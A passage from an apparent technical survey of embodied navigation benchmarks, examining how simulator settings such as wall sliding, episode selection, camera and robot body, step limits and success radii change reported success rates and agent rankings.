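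It is often hard to find out whether an experiment allowed sliding. Habitat assembles its settings from several configuration files, so sliding is on even in a project that never mentions it. VLN researchers commonly leave it on. Among the surveyed papers with standard results for continuous VLN, *Successful but Unsafe* found only three that stated whether sliding was allowed.

### VLN agents when walls block

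The StreamVLN and JanusVLN results quoted earlier come from an October 2026 study by He and colleagues, who call sliding "permissive contact" and blocking "strict contact." The "physical executability gap" in the study's title is the difference between choosing a sensible direction and being able to move that way. They also tested a third agent, DualVLN, which lost only 13.8 points under strict contact, falling from 65.31% to 51.50%. It stayed in first place, while the other two agents swapped second and third.

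The share of steps with a collision also rose, from 9% to 34% for DualVLN and from 23% to 68% for StreamVLN. A robot stopped against a wall keeps hitting it until the agent turns away, so one bad decision can produce hundreds of collisions. The share of steps with a collision is therefore not the share of decisions that were bad.

He and colleagues tested only DualVLN and their own method on RxR, and only under strict contact, so their study doesn't measure the drop on that dataset. *Successful but Unsafe*, from the same month, compares both rules for six agents on R2R-CE and two on RxR-CE. The last column of the table shows results with a "guard", a small program that overrides forward steps likely to cause a collision.

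| Agent and dataset | SR, sliding | SR, blocking | Retention | SR, blocking with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav, R2R-CE | 67.5 | 31.4 | 47% | 60.7 |
| ETP-R1, R2R-CE | 64.6 | 50.5 | 78% | 57.4 |
| ETPNav, R2R-CE | 56.9 | 41.5 | 73% | 52.2 |
| StreamVLN, R2R-CE | 56.0 | 27.7 | 49% | 50.1 |
| CMA, R2R-CE | 30.2 | 12.1 | 40% | 24.7 |
| Seq2Seq, R2R-CE | 22.1 | 10.4 | 47% | not tested |
| ETP-R1, RxR-CE | 64.4 | 24.9 | 39% | 52.9 |
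| ETPNav, RxR-CE | 58.0 | 23.4 | 40% | 49.7 |

StreamVLN lost 27 points in one study and 28 in the other, which is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one team's code. The ranking changes here too, with OmniNav falling from first to third. ETP-R1 and ETPNav look fairly tolerant of blocking on R2R-CE but lose 35 to 40 points on RxR-CE. RxR-CE has longer routes and a different robot body, cameras and turn angle, so the cause of the larger loss is unclear.

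The robot seems to have got stuck in most of the lost episodes. With sliding, 39% to 57% of the successful R2R-CE episodes included at least one collision. Depending on the agent, 44% to 91% of the successes with a collision became failures under blocking, compared with 11% to 42% of those without one. Many agents repeat the blocked step. ETP-R1 ordered a forward step 28,428 times from a position and heading where an earlier one had failed, and the new step failed every time.

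The guard's results suggest that this failure has a simple cause. One of the guard's two rules forbids repeating a forward step that has just failed and turns the robot towards free space. That rule alone raised ETP-R1's success rate from 50.5% to 57.6%, as much as the full guard did. With the full guard, the five R2R-CE agents also rank in the same order as they did with sliding. A low score under blocking therefore partly reflects whether an agent has a simple routine for backing out, and is a weaker measure of whether it understood the instruction. ETPNav normally has such a routine, which retries a blocked step at other angles, but it was disabled for all runs, so the score of ETPNav as released might have dropped less.

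Each study also proposes a method that benefits from the stricter test. *Successful but Unsafe* proposes the guard, which raises success on R2R-CE by 7 to 29 points under blocking but changes it by less than a point under sliding. The guard needs depth images from all around the robot. He and colleagues propose VeSTA, which keeps DualVLN's high-level planner and retrains the part that proposes short movements. During training, a simulator with strict contact tests the proposals and penalises those that collide, and a second network learns to choose among the proposals.

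Under strict contact on R2R, VeSTA cut the share of steps with a collision from 34.0% to 12.7%. Its success rate was 53.56% against DualVLN's 51.50%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.11 to 4.19 points, so it may not have improved success. In episodes where DualVLN had never collided, VeSTA succeeded about 5 points less often. He and colleagues report no score for VeSTA under the permissive rule, which most VLN papers use, so it is unknown whether it would lead there. They also have a stake in the stricter test, which is a reason to treat VeSTA's ranking with care. That stake hardly affects the finding about sliding, because the finding rests on other teams' agents and a separate group reproduced it.

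### Image-goal agents trained with and without sliding

The VLN studies changed the rule only at test time, but *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) also changed it in training. In image-goal navigation, the agent has to reach the place where a given photograph was taken. Two recent agents had nearly equal reported success rates, 92% for FGPrompt and 94% for DEBiT, although FGPrompt is far smaller. DEBiT's vision network had first learned to estimate the relative position of two cameras from their images, whereas FGPrompt learned everything from navigation rewards. The comparison seemed to show that this pretraining was unnecessary.

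Monaci and colleagues inspected the public code of six navigation projects and found that five switched sliding off. The sixth, FGPrompt, left it on, which they confirmed by running the program. They then trained both designs in Habitat under identical conditions, with 72 Gibson buildings for training and 14 for testing. An episode succeeded if the agent stopped within 1 m of the goal in at most 1,000 steps.

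| Training and test | FGPrompt's design, SR | FGPrompt's design, SPL | DEBiT, SR | DEBiT, SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with sliding | 83.6 | 42.1 | 90.5 | 60.3 |
| Trained with sliding, tested without | 54.6 | 27.5 | 59.5 | 35.4 |
| Trained and tested without sliding | 31.7 | 18.7 | 81.7 | 52.0 |

DEBiT leads by 7 points with sliding throughout and by 50 without it. Monaci and colleagues conclude that the recent success of small agents trained only by navigation rewards was mostly due to the sliding setting. Two of the three researchers also helped create DEBiT, but they tested other designs too. When sliding was turned off, a version of FGPrompt's network without one of its special layers fell from 83.2% to 44.6%, and a transformer version fell from 71.1% to 35.3%.

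In the middle row of the table, FGPrompt's design, tested without sliding, does 23 points better after training with sliding than after training without it, so sliding does more than make the test easier. Monaci and colleagues suggest that an untrained agent that can't slide keeps getting stuck, rarely reaches the goal and so gets little practice at comparing the goal photograph with what it sees. In support, they transferred only the vision network from the agent trained with sliding and retrained the rest without it, which gave 38.5%, still above 31.7%. DEBiT, whose vision network was already trained, did worse after training with sliding, apparently because it learned to rely on walls.

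FGPrompt's design achieved its best result without sliding, 65.7%, after training with sliding and then for another 100 million steps without it. So some of its skill did not depend on sliding. But a reader who saw only the scores with sliding would have expected the two agents to be almost equally good on a robot that stops at walls.

### Ending the episode and computing forces

Some benchmarks penalize collisions directly. Kadian and colleagues counted a PointNav episode as a failure after more than 40 collisions, to protect their real robot and because an agent that collided that often was usually stuck. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) used the same limit and turned off sliding.

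*VLNVerse* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a VLN benchmark built on Isaac Sim, has a much harsher rule. In its strict mode, an episode fails as soon as an obstacle pushes the robot aside by 0.1 m. In the other mode, the robot teleports between waypoints, and obstacles matter only where it lands. Lin and colleagues tested agents driven by a general-purpose language model on 200 sampled routes. One agent, which keeps a map of where it has been, succeeded in 25.5% of episodes with teleporting and 16.7% in strict mode.

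They then prompted this agent to reason step by step. With teleporting, the agent came close enough to the goal at some point in 72% of episodes, up from 55%. In strict mode, the share stayed at 22% to 23%. Most strict episodes ended before the reasoning could help, so a researcher with only the strict scores would have wrongly concluded that it was useless.

VLN-PE, the Isaac Sim benchmark, lets the robot continue after a collision but simulates its body. Wang and colleagues transferred the 90 Matterport3D buildings to the simulator and had volunteers close holes in the scanned floors where a robot's leg could get stuck. When an agent orders a step, a separately trained walking controller moves the legs. The robot counts as fallen if it tilts more than 15 degrees sideways or 35 degrees forwards or backwards, or if its body drops too low. It counts as stuck if it moves less than 0.2 m and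 turns less than 15 degrees in 50 steps.

Wang and colleagues tested five agents on a simulated humanoid. Seq2Seq and CMA are small networks with about 36 million parameters, and NaVid has 7 billion. RDP, which Wang and colleagues designed, uses a diffusion model to plan several movements at once. VLMaps builds a map and needs no navigation training. On the 1,347 episodes in unseen buildings, the three agents taken directly from Habitat had success rates of 15.0% (Seq2Seq), 16.0% (CMA) and 22.4% (NaVid). With these three agents, the humanoid fell over in 9% to 15% of episodes.

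Wang and colleagues report declines from Habitat of 10%, 16% and 18%. These are presumably percentage points, which would put the Habitat scores at about 25%, 32% and 40%. Each agent would then have lost 40% to 50% of its success, more than the 34% in their summary.

Only part of that loss comes from walking. Wang and colleagues also ran CMA in a mode in which the humanoid jumps instantly to the end of each step, and it succeeded in 21.7% of episodes. If its Habitat score was about 32%, then roughly 10 of the 16 points lost were due to the new images, the higher camera or other differences between the platforms, and the remaining 6 were due to physical movement.

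Wang and colleagues tested the effect of physics more cleanly by training versions of CMA from scratch inside VLN-PE. One version, trained on instant movements, succeeded in 21.3% of episodes when tested with instant movements and 13.5% when tested with the walking controller. Another, trained on data recorded while walking, succeeded in 18.8% of episodes with the controller and fell in 19%, compared with 26% for the first version. Much of the first version's drop in success therefore came from movements that were missing from its training data.

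Wang and colleagues also varied the lighting. The table gives success rates in unseen buildings under bright ceiling light, under dim ceiling light, and with only a lamp on the robot.

| Agent and sensors | Bright | Dim | Robot's lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid, camera | 22.42 | 9.95 | 11.17 |
| CMA, camera and depth | 18.78 | 17.37 | 17.04 |
| RDP, camera and depth | 21.98 | 22.27 | 22.78 |

NaVid's success rate fell by more than half in dim light, while those of CMA and RDP, which use depth, hardly changed. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the depth sensor, whose readings they left intact, as RobustNav did. But the versions of CMA and RDP in this table had been trained in VLN-PE, while NaVid had been trained only on other data. CMA and RDP's familiarity with the simulator's images could explain some of the gap.

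### Step length, turn angle and motion noise

Most of these agents choose among a few fixed movements rather than steering continuously, and the size of those movements is also a setting. A forward step is usually 0.25 m. Turns are 10 degrees in the original Habitat set-up and in Monaci and colleagues' tests, 15 degrees in *Image2Sim*, and 30 degrees in RobustNav.

A step of 0.25 m is small enough for a success radius of 0.2 m, because a robot walking straight at the goal always has a stopping point within 0.125 m of it. The turn angle matters more. If the goal lies exactly between two possible headings, a robot with 10-degree turns is off course by 5 degrees and one with 30-degree turns by 15. Over 5 m, the error grows to 0.44 m or 1.29 m unless the agent corrects it. If it corrects by zigzagging between the two headings, the path becomes longer by a factor of 1/cos 5° or 1/cos 15°. This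 limits the SPL credit for such an episode to 0.996 with 10-degree turns and 0.966 with 30-degree turns.

However, large turns use fewer actions, which matters when the step limit is 200 or 500. Turning around takes 6 actions at 30 degrees and 18 at 10 degrees. In the doorway example, 30-degree turns would cut the honest route from 24 moves to 16. Kadian and colleagues changed from 10 to 30 degrees to reduce the number of stops, because their real robot stopped after each action and every stop and start made its position estimate worse.

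Simulated movements are also exact unless the experimenters add actuation noise, which is random error in how the robot carries out a command. Kadian and colleagues used a noise model based on motion-capture recordings of a real LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. For each movement command, the simulator draws the displacement from a two-dimensional normal distribution for that type of action. The same sequence of commands can then take the agent to very different places.

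Errors in heading usually push a robot further off course than errors in distance. For example, if each turn has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the typical heading error after 20 turns is 2 × √20, or about 9 degrees, which puts the robot 0.8 m off course over the next 5 m. If each forward step has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 cm, 20 steps add a typical error of only 4.5 cm to the distance. An agent with a perfect position sensor, like RobustNav's PointNav agents, can correct both kinds of error.

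### Errors that the simulator forgives

Sliding protects an agent from the same kind of heading error. Suppose a blurred image or a noisy turn leaves a robot in a corridor pointing 15 degrees into the wall. With sliding, a forward step still carries it 0.25 × cos 15°, or 0.24 m, down the corridor, so it loses only 3% of the step. Even at 45 degrees, it keeps 71% of its movement. With blocking, it makes no progress at either angle until it turns. A corruption that makes an agent steer badly may therefore barely lower its success rate in a simulator with sliding, and the agent will look robust because sliding compensated for its errors.

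The size of this effect is unknown because the two October studies compared the contact rules only on clean images. Blocking may not lower retention and could even raise it, because an agent that already gets stuck in half its episodes on clean images has fewer successes to lose. To measure the effect, experimenters would have to run each agent four times, with and without the corruption under each rule.

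Collision counts can also miss collisions in which the robot slides. Some VLN programs count a collision only when a forward step moves the robot by less than a tenth of a millimetre, and a sliding robot moves farther than that. *Successful but Unsafe* found that this test classed 78% to 88% of the episodes with contact as collision-free. ETP-R1 had a collision in 6.4% of its successful episodes according to this test, but in 41.7% according to the simulator's own record.

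Blocking also differs from real collisions. He et al. point out that it leaves out slipping, soft obstacles and contact from which a robot could recover, and a real robot that brushes a wall at a shallow angle may well scrape along it. Exact repetition may also make blocking too harsh. ETP-R1 failed every time it repeated a blocked step, partly because the simulator reproduced its position and heading perfectly. On a robot with motion noise, another attempt might have got past the obstacle.

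## Which scenes, episodes and robot bodies are used

The building, the route and the robot's width all affect how often an agent runs into a wall. A benchmark's designers fix all three when they create the episodes, and these choices can change the success rate as much as a severe corruption does.

### How designers create the episodes

Designers usually have a program draw random start and goal positions and discard unsuitable pairs. In *HumanoidVLN*, the program first slices the building's 3D model at body height to get a flat map of the obstacles. It widens each obstacle by the radius of the largest of four humanoid robots, so every remaining route is wide enough for all four. It then picks a start and a goal at random and connects them with A*, a standard path-search algorithm. Finally, a simulated robot walks the route, and the program draws a new pair if the robot can't finish it stably.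 This produced 933 episodes with a median route length of 9.97 m.

Each filter also removes some kind of difficulty. *HumanoidVLN* uses only scenes with at least 100 m² of walkable floor, which rules out small flats. Widening the obstacles for the largest robot removes the gaps that only a small robot could use. A coarser obstacle map loses more of the tight spots, so the remaining episodes lie in more open space. In *NavArena*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from photorealistic 3D captures of more than 2,000 scenes and compared their obstacle map with exact collision checks. The map wrongly marked about 6% of positions as blocked with 5 cm cells and about 13% with 10 cm cells.

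The mix of easy and hard episodes affects robustness scores as well as success rates. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of easy episodes and 40% of hard ones, and a blurred camera lowers these rates to 87% and 16%. The table shows the result for two invented test sets.

| Test set | SR, clean | SR, blurred | Points lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 80.0 | 72.8 | 7.2 | 91% |
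| 20% easy, 80% hard | 50.0 | 30.2 | 19.8 | 60% |

The agent and the blur are the same in both rows. With a threshold of 90% retention, the agent counts as robust on the first set but clearly not on the second. Real agents can behave this way. In RobustNav's spatter results, success fell much further on long routes than on short ones. If a paper reports clean and corrupted scores for each range of path lengths, a reader can recompute the retention for any mix of lengths.

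### How performance falls with path length

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of episode difficulty in NavArena, where each task has its own 600 test episodes (180 easy, 240 medium and 180 hard). The harder groups have longer routes. Four agents built only for image-goal navigation (NaviBridger, GNM, NoMaD and ViNT) succeeded 72% to 91% less often on the hard episodes than on the easy ones. For comparison, the strongest spatter in RobustNav made the PointNav camera agent succeed 66% less often.

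The harder episodes also had larger step budgets, of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 steps, so the agents' failures on long routes were not simply due to a fixed step limit. Wang and colleagues suggest that errors in perception and control build up along the route, but they did not test this separately.

Two ObjectNav agents, Uni-NaVid and PoliFormer, lost less (32% and 43%). Their smaller losses are not evidence that they cope better with distance, because they ran on different episodes. Across all the data NavArena generated, ObjectNav routes average 3.51 m, while routes for PointNav and image goals average 7.35 m. If the test episodes follow the same pattern, a hard ObjectNav episode may be no longer than an ordinary image-goal episode.

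The same two agents did far worse on the hard episodes of another benchmark. *NavVerse* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested them with a simulated four-legged Spot robot in indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and scenes that connect the two. It divided the ObjectNav episodes by path length into three equal groups, with cutoffs at 8.07 m and 28.28 m. Uni-NaVid's success rate fell from 21.10% in the shortest group to 1.83% in the longest, a relative drop of 91%, and PoliFormer's fell from 15.60% to zero. The label "hard" is difficult to interpret unless a paper also gives the path lengths in metres.

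On NavVerse's VLN episodes, Uni-NaVid succeeded slightly more often on medium-length routes (14.00%) than on short ones (13.33%), but its success rate fell to 4.67% on long ones.

### The main episode sets

Most results in this field come from a few validation sets. *CLOSER* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of the first three sets in the table, and *RTNav* (Lee, Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives the size of the fourth.

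| Set | Task | Validation episodes | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson | ObjectNav | 1,000 | 6 object categories |
| HM3D v1 | ObjectNav | 2,000 | 6 object categories |
| HM3D v2 | ObjectNav | 1,000 | the same 6 categories |
| HM3D-OVON, unseen categories | ObjectNav | 3,000 | 49 object categories |
| R2R-CE, unseen buildings | VLN | 1,839 | routes described in English |
| RxR-CE, unseen buildings, English part | VLN | 3,669 | routes described in English |

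Researchers have made several episode sets from the Gibson buildings. Savva and colleagues reported PointNav scores on a different set from the one in the table.

An agent's score depends heavily on the dataset. Wu and colleagues ran eight ObjectNav systems on Gibson, HM3D v1 and HM3D v2, and all eight scored highest on Gibson and lowest on HM3D v1. VLFM, for example, succeeded in 84.0% of episodes on Gibson, 63.6% on HM3D v2 and 52.5% on HM3D v1.

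HM3D-OVON replaces the six categories with 379 in total, according to *HM3D-OVON* (2024), which introduced it. The dataset covers 181 buildings, 36 of them for evaluation. One of its three validation sets uses categories from training, another uses near-synonyms (an agent trained on "couch" has to find a "sofa"), and the third uses categories unlike any in training.

A paper also has to name the set of categories it tests on, because the gap between two agents can depend on it. *FOM-Nav* (Chabal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the agents MTU3D and Uni-NaVid. MTU3D leads by almost 14 points on the familiar categories (55.0% against 41.3%), but by only about one point on the unseen categories.

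Objects are harder to recognize in OVON than in HM3D, but the searches are shorter. In *EffiNav*, Yin and Ma (2026) measured a median shortest path from start to goal of 6.02 m in HM3D and 5.07 m in OVON. Many OVON goals are less than 4 m away, and objects within 3 m are often visible from the start, so an agent may only have to turn around to find them. A corruption that mainly disrupts exploration would therefore probably do less harm on OVON than on HM3D, while one that disrupts recognition might do more.

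### Two versions of HM3D

A result such as "the agent reaches 64% on HM3D" is ambiguous because it can refer to either of two episode sets. v1 comes from AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2022* (2022), which used 120 buildings, 20 of them for validation. v2 comes from AI Habitat's *Habitat Navigation Challenge 2023* (2023), which used 216 buildings, 36 of them for validation. v2 also has better object annotations, and its episodes never require the robot to change floors.

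Chabal and colleagues show how much stairs affect results. They tested agents on v2 and on the single-floor episodes of v1, and they also report results for all of v1. For PIRLNav and RIM, the results on all of v1 were previously published.

| Agent | SR, v1, all episodes | SR, v1, one floor only | SR, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM | 52.0 | 64.7 | 64.0 |
| FOM-Nav | 57.3 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| PIRLNav | 70.4 | 71.6 | 66.0 |
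| RIM | 57.8 | 63.0 | 58.4 |

PIRLNav beats FOM-Nav by 13 points on all of v1, but FOM-Nav leads once the episodes with stairs are removed. FOM-Nav and VLFM treat stairs as obstacles. If they fail every episode that needs stairs, such episodes make up about a fifth of v1, judging by their scores. Whether to include these episodes depends on the robot, since a wheeled robot couldn't climb the stairs.

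For VLFM, the stairs explain almost all of the difference in score between the versions. Its scores also vary little between teams, since Lee and colleagues measured 52.6% on v1 and 64.0% on v2. For PIRLNav and RIM, removing the stairs raises the score, but moving to v2 then lowers it by about 5 points. The other changes between the versions therefore also affect scores, and not in the same direction for every agent.

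Papers also describe the sets inconsistently. *SSTG-Nav* (2026) lists 36 buildings for v2, matching the official page, while Lee and colleagues list 20, the official number for v1. Yin and Ma count 2,019 HM3D episodes, instead of the usual 2,000, in 20 buildings. These discrepancies may be mistakes, but readers can't rule out a different test without the episode file.

### The camera as part of the protocol

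For the six-category HM3D tests, Chabal and colleagues put the camera 0.88 m above the floor with a 79-degree field of view. For OVON, they put it at 1.31 m with a 42-degree field of view. At a distance of 3 m, the first camera covers a strip 4.9 m wide and the second a strip 2.3 m wide. The gap between an agent's HM3D and OVON scores therefore reflects the camera as well as the objects and distances.

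OVON's normal 42-degree view is almost as narrow as the view in RobustNav's narrow-view corruption, which more than halved the PointNav camera agent's success rate. That agent had trained with a wide view, so 42 degrees is not necessarily too narrow for an agent trained with it.

A wider view can also hurt an agent. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) describes AlphaNav, a VLN agent that trained with fields of view from 80 to 100 degrees and receives the camera's parameters as input. It kept 71% of its success rate at 60 degrees but only 23% at 120 degrees, although both settings lie 20 degrees outside the training range. Further training with other cameras raised its success rate at 120 degrees from 14.7% to as much as 35.7%, but lowered it at the other three settings tested.

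Camera height and tilt also affect performance, though it is less clear how much. *View Invariant Learning for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2025) varied both on R2R-CE and RxR-CE and found most existing agents sensitive to them. But when Wang and colleagues tested StereoNav, height shifts of 0.6 m were among the milder disturbances. The first test also changed the viewing angle, which may explain part of the difference.

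Since agents are sensitive to the camera, experimenters sometimes adapt the robot to the agent. In VLN-PE, Wang and colleagues raised the camera of the Jetbot, a low wheeled robot, to about 1.2 m. Their Jetbot result therefore applies to the robot with the raised camera, not to the standard Jetbot.

### The robot's body

*HumanoidVLN* comes close to a fair comparison of robot bodies because four VLN agents ran on the same 933 episodes with each of four humanoids. An episode ends if the robot falls. The table gives averages over the four agents.

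| Robot | Height | Camera height | Mean SR | Mean SPL | Episodes with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-A | 1.61 m | 1.54 m | 36.7 | 22.7 | 3% |
| Unitree G1 | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 33.7 | 25.2 | 8% |
| Internal-B | 1.17 m | 1.11 m | 32.1 | 23.0 | 8% |
| Unitree H1 | 1.80 m | 1.72 m | 20.8 | 16.6 | 48% |

The agents have their highest success rate on the Internal-A robot but only their third-best SPL, because they reach more goals by longer routes. Their SPL is highest on the G1.

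The H1 is last on both. Its height may be the reason, but each robot has its own walking controller, and the H1's may be worse. With NaVILA, the H1 fell in 71% of episodes and the G1 in 8%, yet their success rates were only 6 points apart, at 21.97% and 28.19%. Most of the H1's extra falls must therefore have happened in episodes that NaVILA would have failed anyway, perhaps because a lost agent walks for longer and has more chances to fall.

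*Beyond Isolation* reports an even larger difference between bodies. OmniNav succeeded in 8.74% of episodes on a four-legged robot, 1.96% on a wheeled one and none on a humanoid. These percentages are consistent with about nine, two and zero successes in roughly 100 episodes per robot. Each robot also ran different routes, and only the four-legged robot's routes regularly included stairs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the body from that of the episodes.

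In NavVerse, Wu and colleagues compared two robots without a navigation agent by giving them correct routes to follow. The four-legged Spot completed every route, while the small, wheeled TurtleBot completed 47.5% on a floor with normal grip and 30.75% on a more slippery one. NavVerse keeps only routes that a simulated robot has completed, so Spot's perfect score would be expected if that robot was Spot. No agent could score much above 50% with the TurtleBot on these routes, however well it understood its surroundings.

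### Step limits and time limits

Most ObjectNav tests allow 500 actions per episode. This limit determines whether a detour lowers the success rate or only SPL. For example, if noisy motion doubles the number of actions an agent needs from 300 to 600, the agent fails with a limit of 500 but succeeds with a lower SPL if the limit is 1,000.

The time limit can also favour one agent over another. NavVerse stops every episode after 300 seconds of simulated time. In its indoor ObjectNav episodes, 60% of PoliFormer's failures were timeouts, compared with 21% for another agent, LongNav-R1, which more often stopped at the wrong place. A longer limit could therefore help PoliFormer much more than LongNav-R1.

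A limit on actions doesn't count the time the agent spends computing. The Habitat simulator waits for the next action, whether the agent takes 20 milliseconds or 2 seconds to choose it. Lee and colleagues replaced the limit of 500 actions with 500 seconds of real time, which includes the time the agent spends computing. Each action takes one second to carry out, so the two limits are equivalent for an agent that decides instantly.

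On HM3D v1, VLFM lost only about one point. BeliefMapNav, a slower system, fell from 65.5% to 27.3%, which took it from first to last among the six existing systems in the test. Lee and colleagues also propose their own agent, designed for real time, so the stricter clock works in their favor. A faster graphics card would also reduce the loss. But time passes while a real robot computes, and scores under an action limit don't account for that.

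### Subsets of a validation set

Researchers often run only part of a validation set, because large models are slow and physics simulation takes a lot of compute. A random subset makes the score less certain. If an agent succeeds half the time, the typical sampling error is about 5 percentage points with 100 episodes and about 1 point with all 1,839 R2R-CE episodes.

Selecting a subset of episodes can also bias the score, and a larger sample doesn't remove that bias. Leaving out stairs raised VLFM's score on HM3D v1 by almost 13 points. VLN-PE, which also leaves out stairs, tests on 1,347 episodes in unseen buildings, compared with 1,839 in R2R-CE. Such a choice can be reasonable for a given robot, but it creates a new episode set, which needs its own name. Chabal and colleagues, for example, label their one-floor version of HM3D v1 as a subset.

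Using a subset of episodes can also distort a robustness test. If an experimenter takes the clean score from an earlier paper and tests the agent under corruption on 100 episodes of their own, the retention reflects the difference between the two episode sets as well as the effect of the corruption.

### What others need to run the same episodes

The name of a dataset is not enough to repeat a test. A paper would have to release:

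- the dataset version and, for every episode, the building, the start position and heading, and the goal or instruction
- the identifiers of the episodes in any subset, and the rule for choosing them
- the robot's width and height, and the camera's height, tilt, field of view and resolution
- the limit on actions or time and, if computing time counts, the hardware
- the random seeds for noise, corruptions and anything that moves.

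Some benchmarks already cover part of this list. *Beyond Isolation* fixes each scene's initial state, the paths of simulated pedestrians and the random seeds in configuration files. In *HumanoidVLN*, each episode has four versions of its instruction, and every agent gets the same one. The team plans to specify which version each episode uses when it releases the benchmark, because other laboratories could otherwise run the same routes with different instructions.

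Google's *RxR-Habitat Competition* asked entrants to certify that their agent used the standard body, sensors and actions. Teams whose agents had a panoramic camera or took larger steps could still submit results, but not as entries to the 2023 challenge.

Lee and colleagues checked that their set-up matched the original. Before they introduced the real-time clock, they ran each existing system on a small HM3D v1 validation set, both in their own software and with the system's official code. The two runs produced the same sequence of actions. This is a much stricter check than comparing success rates, which can be similar by chance even when the protocols differ.

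## What counts as reaching the goal

An agent succeeds only if it issues the stop action within a set distance of a particular point before the step limit. Some ObjectNav tests also require the object to be visible. If any condition fails, the episode scores 0, however good the route was. Batra and colleagues include the stop action because it shows that the agent "believes" it has arrived. Walking past a sofa on the way to somewhere else therefore does not count as finding it.

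The rules in the table differ in the distance, the point and the visibility condition. The first four come from Chattopadhyay and colleagues and from Habitat's 2020 contest. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the last rule, which is the usual one for VLN.

| Task and benchmark | Largest distance | Measured to | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNav, RobustNav | 0.2 m | the goal's coordinates | not required |
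| PointNav, Habitat 2020 | 0.36 m | the goal's coordinates | not required |
| ObjectNav, RobustNav | 1 m | the object | in the camera's view |
| ObjectNav, Habitat 2020 | 0.1 m | a listed viewpoint within 1 m of the object | possible after turning or tilting the camera |
| VLN, R2R-CE | 3 m | the end of the described route | not required |

Habitat's 0.36 m limit is twice the radius of the simulated robot. On an open floor, it covers 3.2 times as much area as RobustNav's limit, and the VLN limit covers 225 times as much as RobustNav's.

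The step limit can matter as much as the distance. In *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored agents both with the usual 500 steps and with a limit that depends on the goal's distance. The variable limit is five times the number of steps needed to cover that distance in a straight line and turn one full circle. For a goal 6 m away, with 0.25 m steps and 30-degree turns, the limit is 5 × (24 + 12) = 180 steps. Two simple exploration methods scored 83.8% and 79.9% with 500 steps, but 69.5% and 57.2% with the variable limit, so the gap between them grew from 3.9 to 12.3 percentage points.

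### The distance limit and retention

A corruption that makes an agent stop less precisely can look harmless or severe depending on the distance limit. Suppose a PointNav agent always gets to the goal but misjudges its position slightly, with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ along each horizontal axis. Its chance of stopping within a distance r of the goal is then 1 − exp(−r²/(2σ²)). The table shows the effect of a corruption that doubles σ from 10 to 20 cm.

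| Distance limit | SR, σ = 10 cm | SR, σ = 20 cm | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 86.5 | 39.3 | 46% |
| 0.36 m | 99.8 | 80.2 | 80% |
| 1 m | 100 | 100 | 100% |

The agent steers equally well in every row. A robot that has to dock with a charger needs the precision tested in the first row, but one that only has to enter the right room does not.

A strict limit also hides near misses. In Habitat's 2020 PointNav contest, the runner-up's agent ended its episodes closer to the goal on average than the winner's (1.82 m against 2.29 m) but succeeded less often (19% of episodes against 28%). Batra and colleagues point out that an agent that walks 30 m and stops just outside the limit scores the same as one that never moves. They also warn that small motion errors can move an agent's stopping point across the limit in either direction, so its score can vary even when its paths are nearly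 identical.

### Stopping places around an object

For ObjectNav, Habitat's organisers listed the acceptable stopping places, called viewpoints, before any agent ran. They laid a grid over the floor, spaced at half the robot's radius. They kept the points that the robot could occupy, that were within 1 m of the box around the object, and from which a well-aimed camera could see the object. An agent succeeds if it stops within 0.1 m of a viewpoint, measured along a walkable path. It doesn't have to face the object, because the organisers wanted to test navigation rather than how well the agent frames a picture.

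Papers often shorten this rule. *OpenFrontier* (2026), for example, gives it as stopping within 1 m of the object at a place from which the object can be seen. The short version is equivalent only if the list is complete. The 2020 robot had a radius of 0.18 m, so the grid points were 9 cm apart, and any position inside a fully listed area was within 7 cm of a listed point. But if the list has a gap on one side of a kitchen island, an agent that stops there can fail even if it is next to the sink.

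Zhou and colleagues measured how much this affects people's scores. For each benchmark, one volunteer with no research background steered the simulated robot through 100 episodes using only its camera. The table shows how the same stops score under different limits on the distance to a viewpoint. In the last column, stops farther away also count if the target was visible in one of the last three images.

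| Benchmark | 0.1 m | 0.25 m | 1 m | 1 m or target visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM3D v1 | 43 | 79 | 85 | 97 |
| HM3D v2 | 55 | 77 | 89 | 93 |
| Matterport3D | 29 | 64 | 71 | 85 |

The volunteers thought they had succeeded in more than 95% of episodes. On HM3D v1, the 0.1 m rule accepted fewer than half of their stops, and allowing an extra 15 cm raised the score by 36 points. Each row comes from one person, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about people in general, but the differences within a row depend only on the rule.

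Zhou and colleagues adopted the 1 m limit for the fourteen general-purpose AI models they tested. A viewpoint can be 1 m from the object, so a stop almost 2 m from the object can count as success under this limit. The models' scores are not directly comparable with scores under the 0.1 m rule.

Crediting visible targets helped some models much more than others. On HM3D v2, Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 scored 68% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 65% under the 1 m rule, but when visible targets counted, Haiku scored 72% and GPT-5.5 scored 83%. With 100 episodes, Haiku's three-point lead under the 1 m rule could easily be chance. The visibility score has weaknesses too. Another AI model judged the images, no person checked its answers, and an agent can get credit for seeing a chair across a room without reaching it.

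However, some of the rejected stops were clearly correct. In one episode, the agent stopped in front of a television that nobody had labelled. The nearest accepted stopping place was 17.96 m away, so the stop would have been rejected even under a generous distance limit.

### Oracle success

Oracle success removes the stop requirement. An episode counts as a success if the agent was within the distance limit at any moment, as if an all-knowing observer had told it when to stop. The gap between oracle success and ordinary success roughly shows how often an agent reaches the goal without stopping there.

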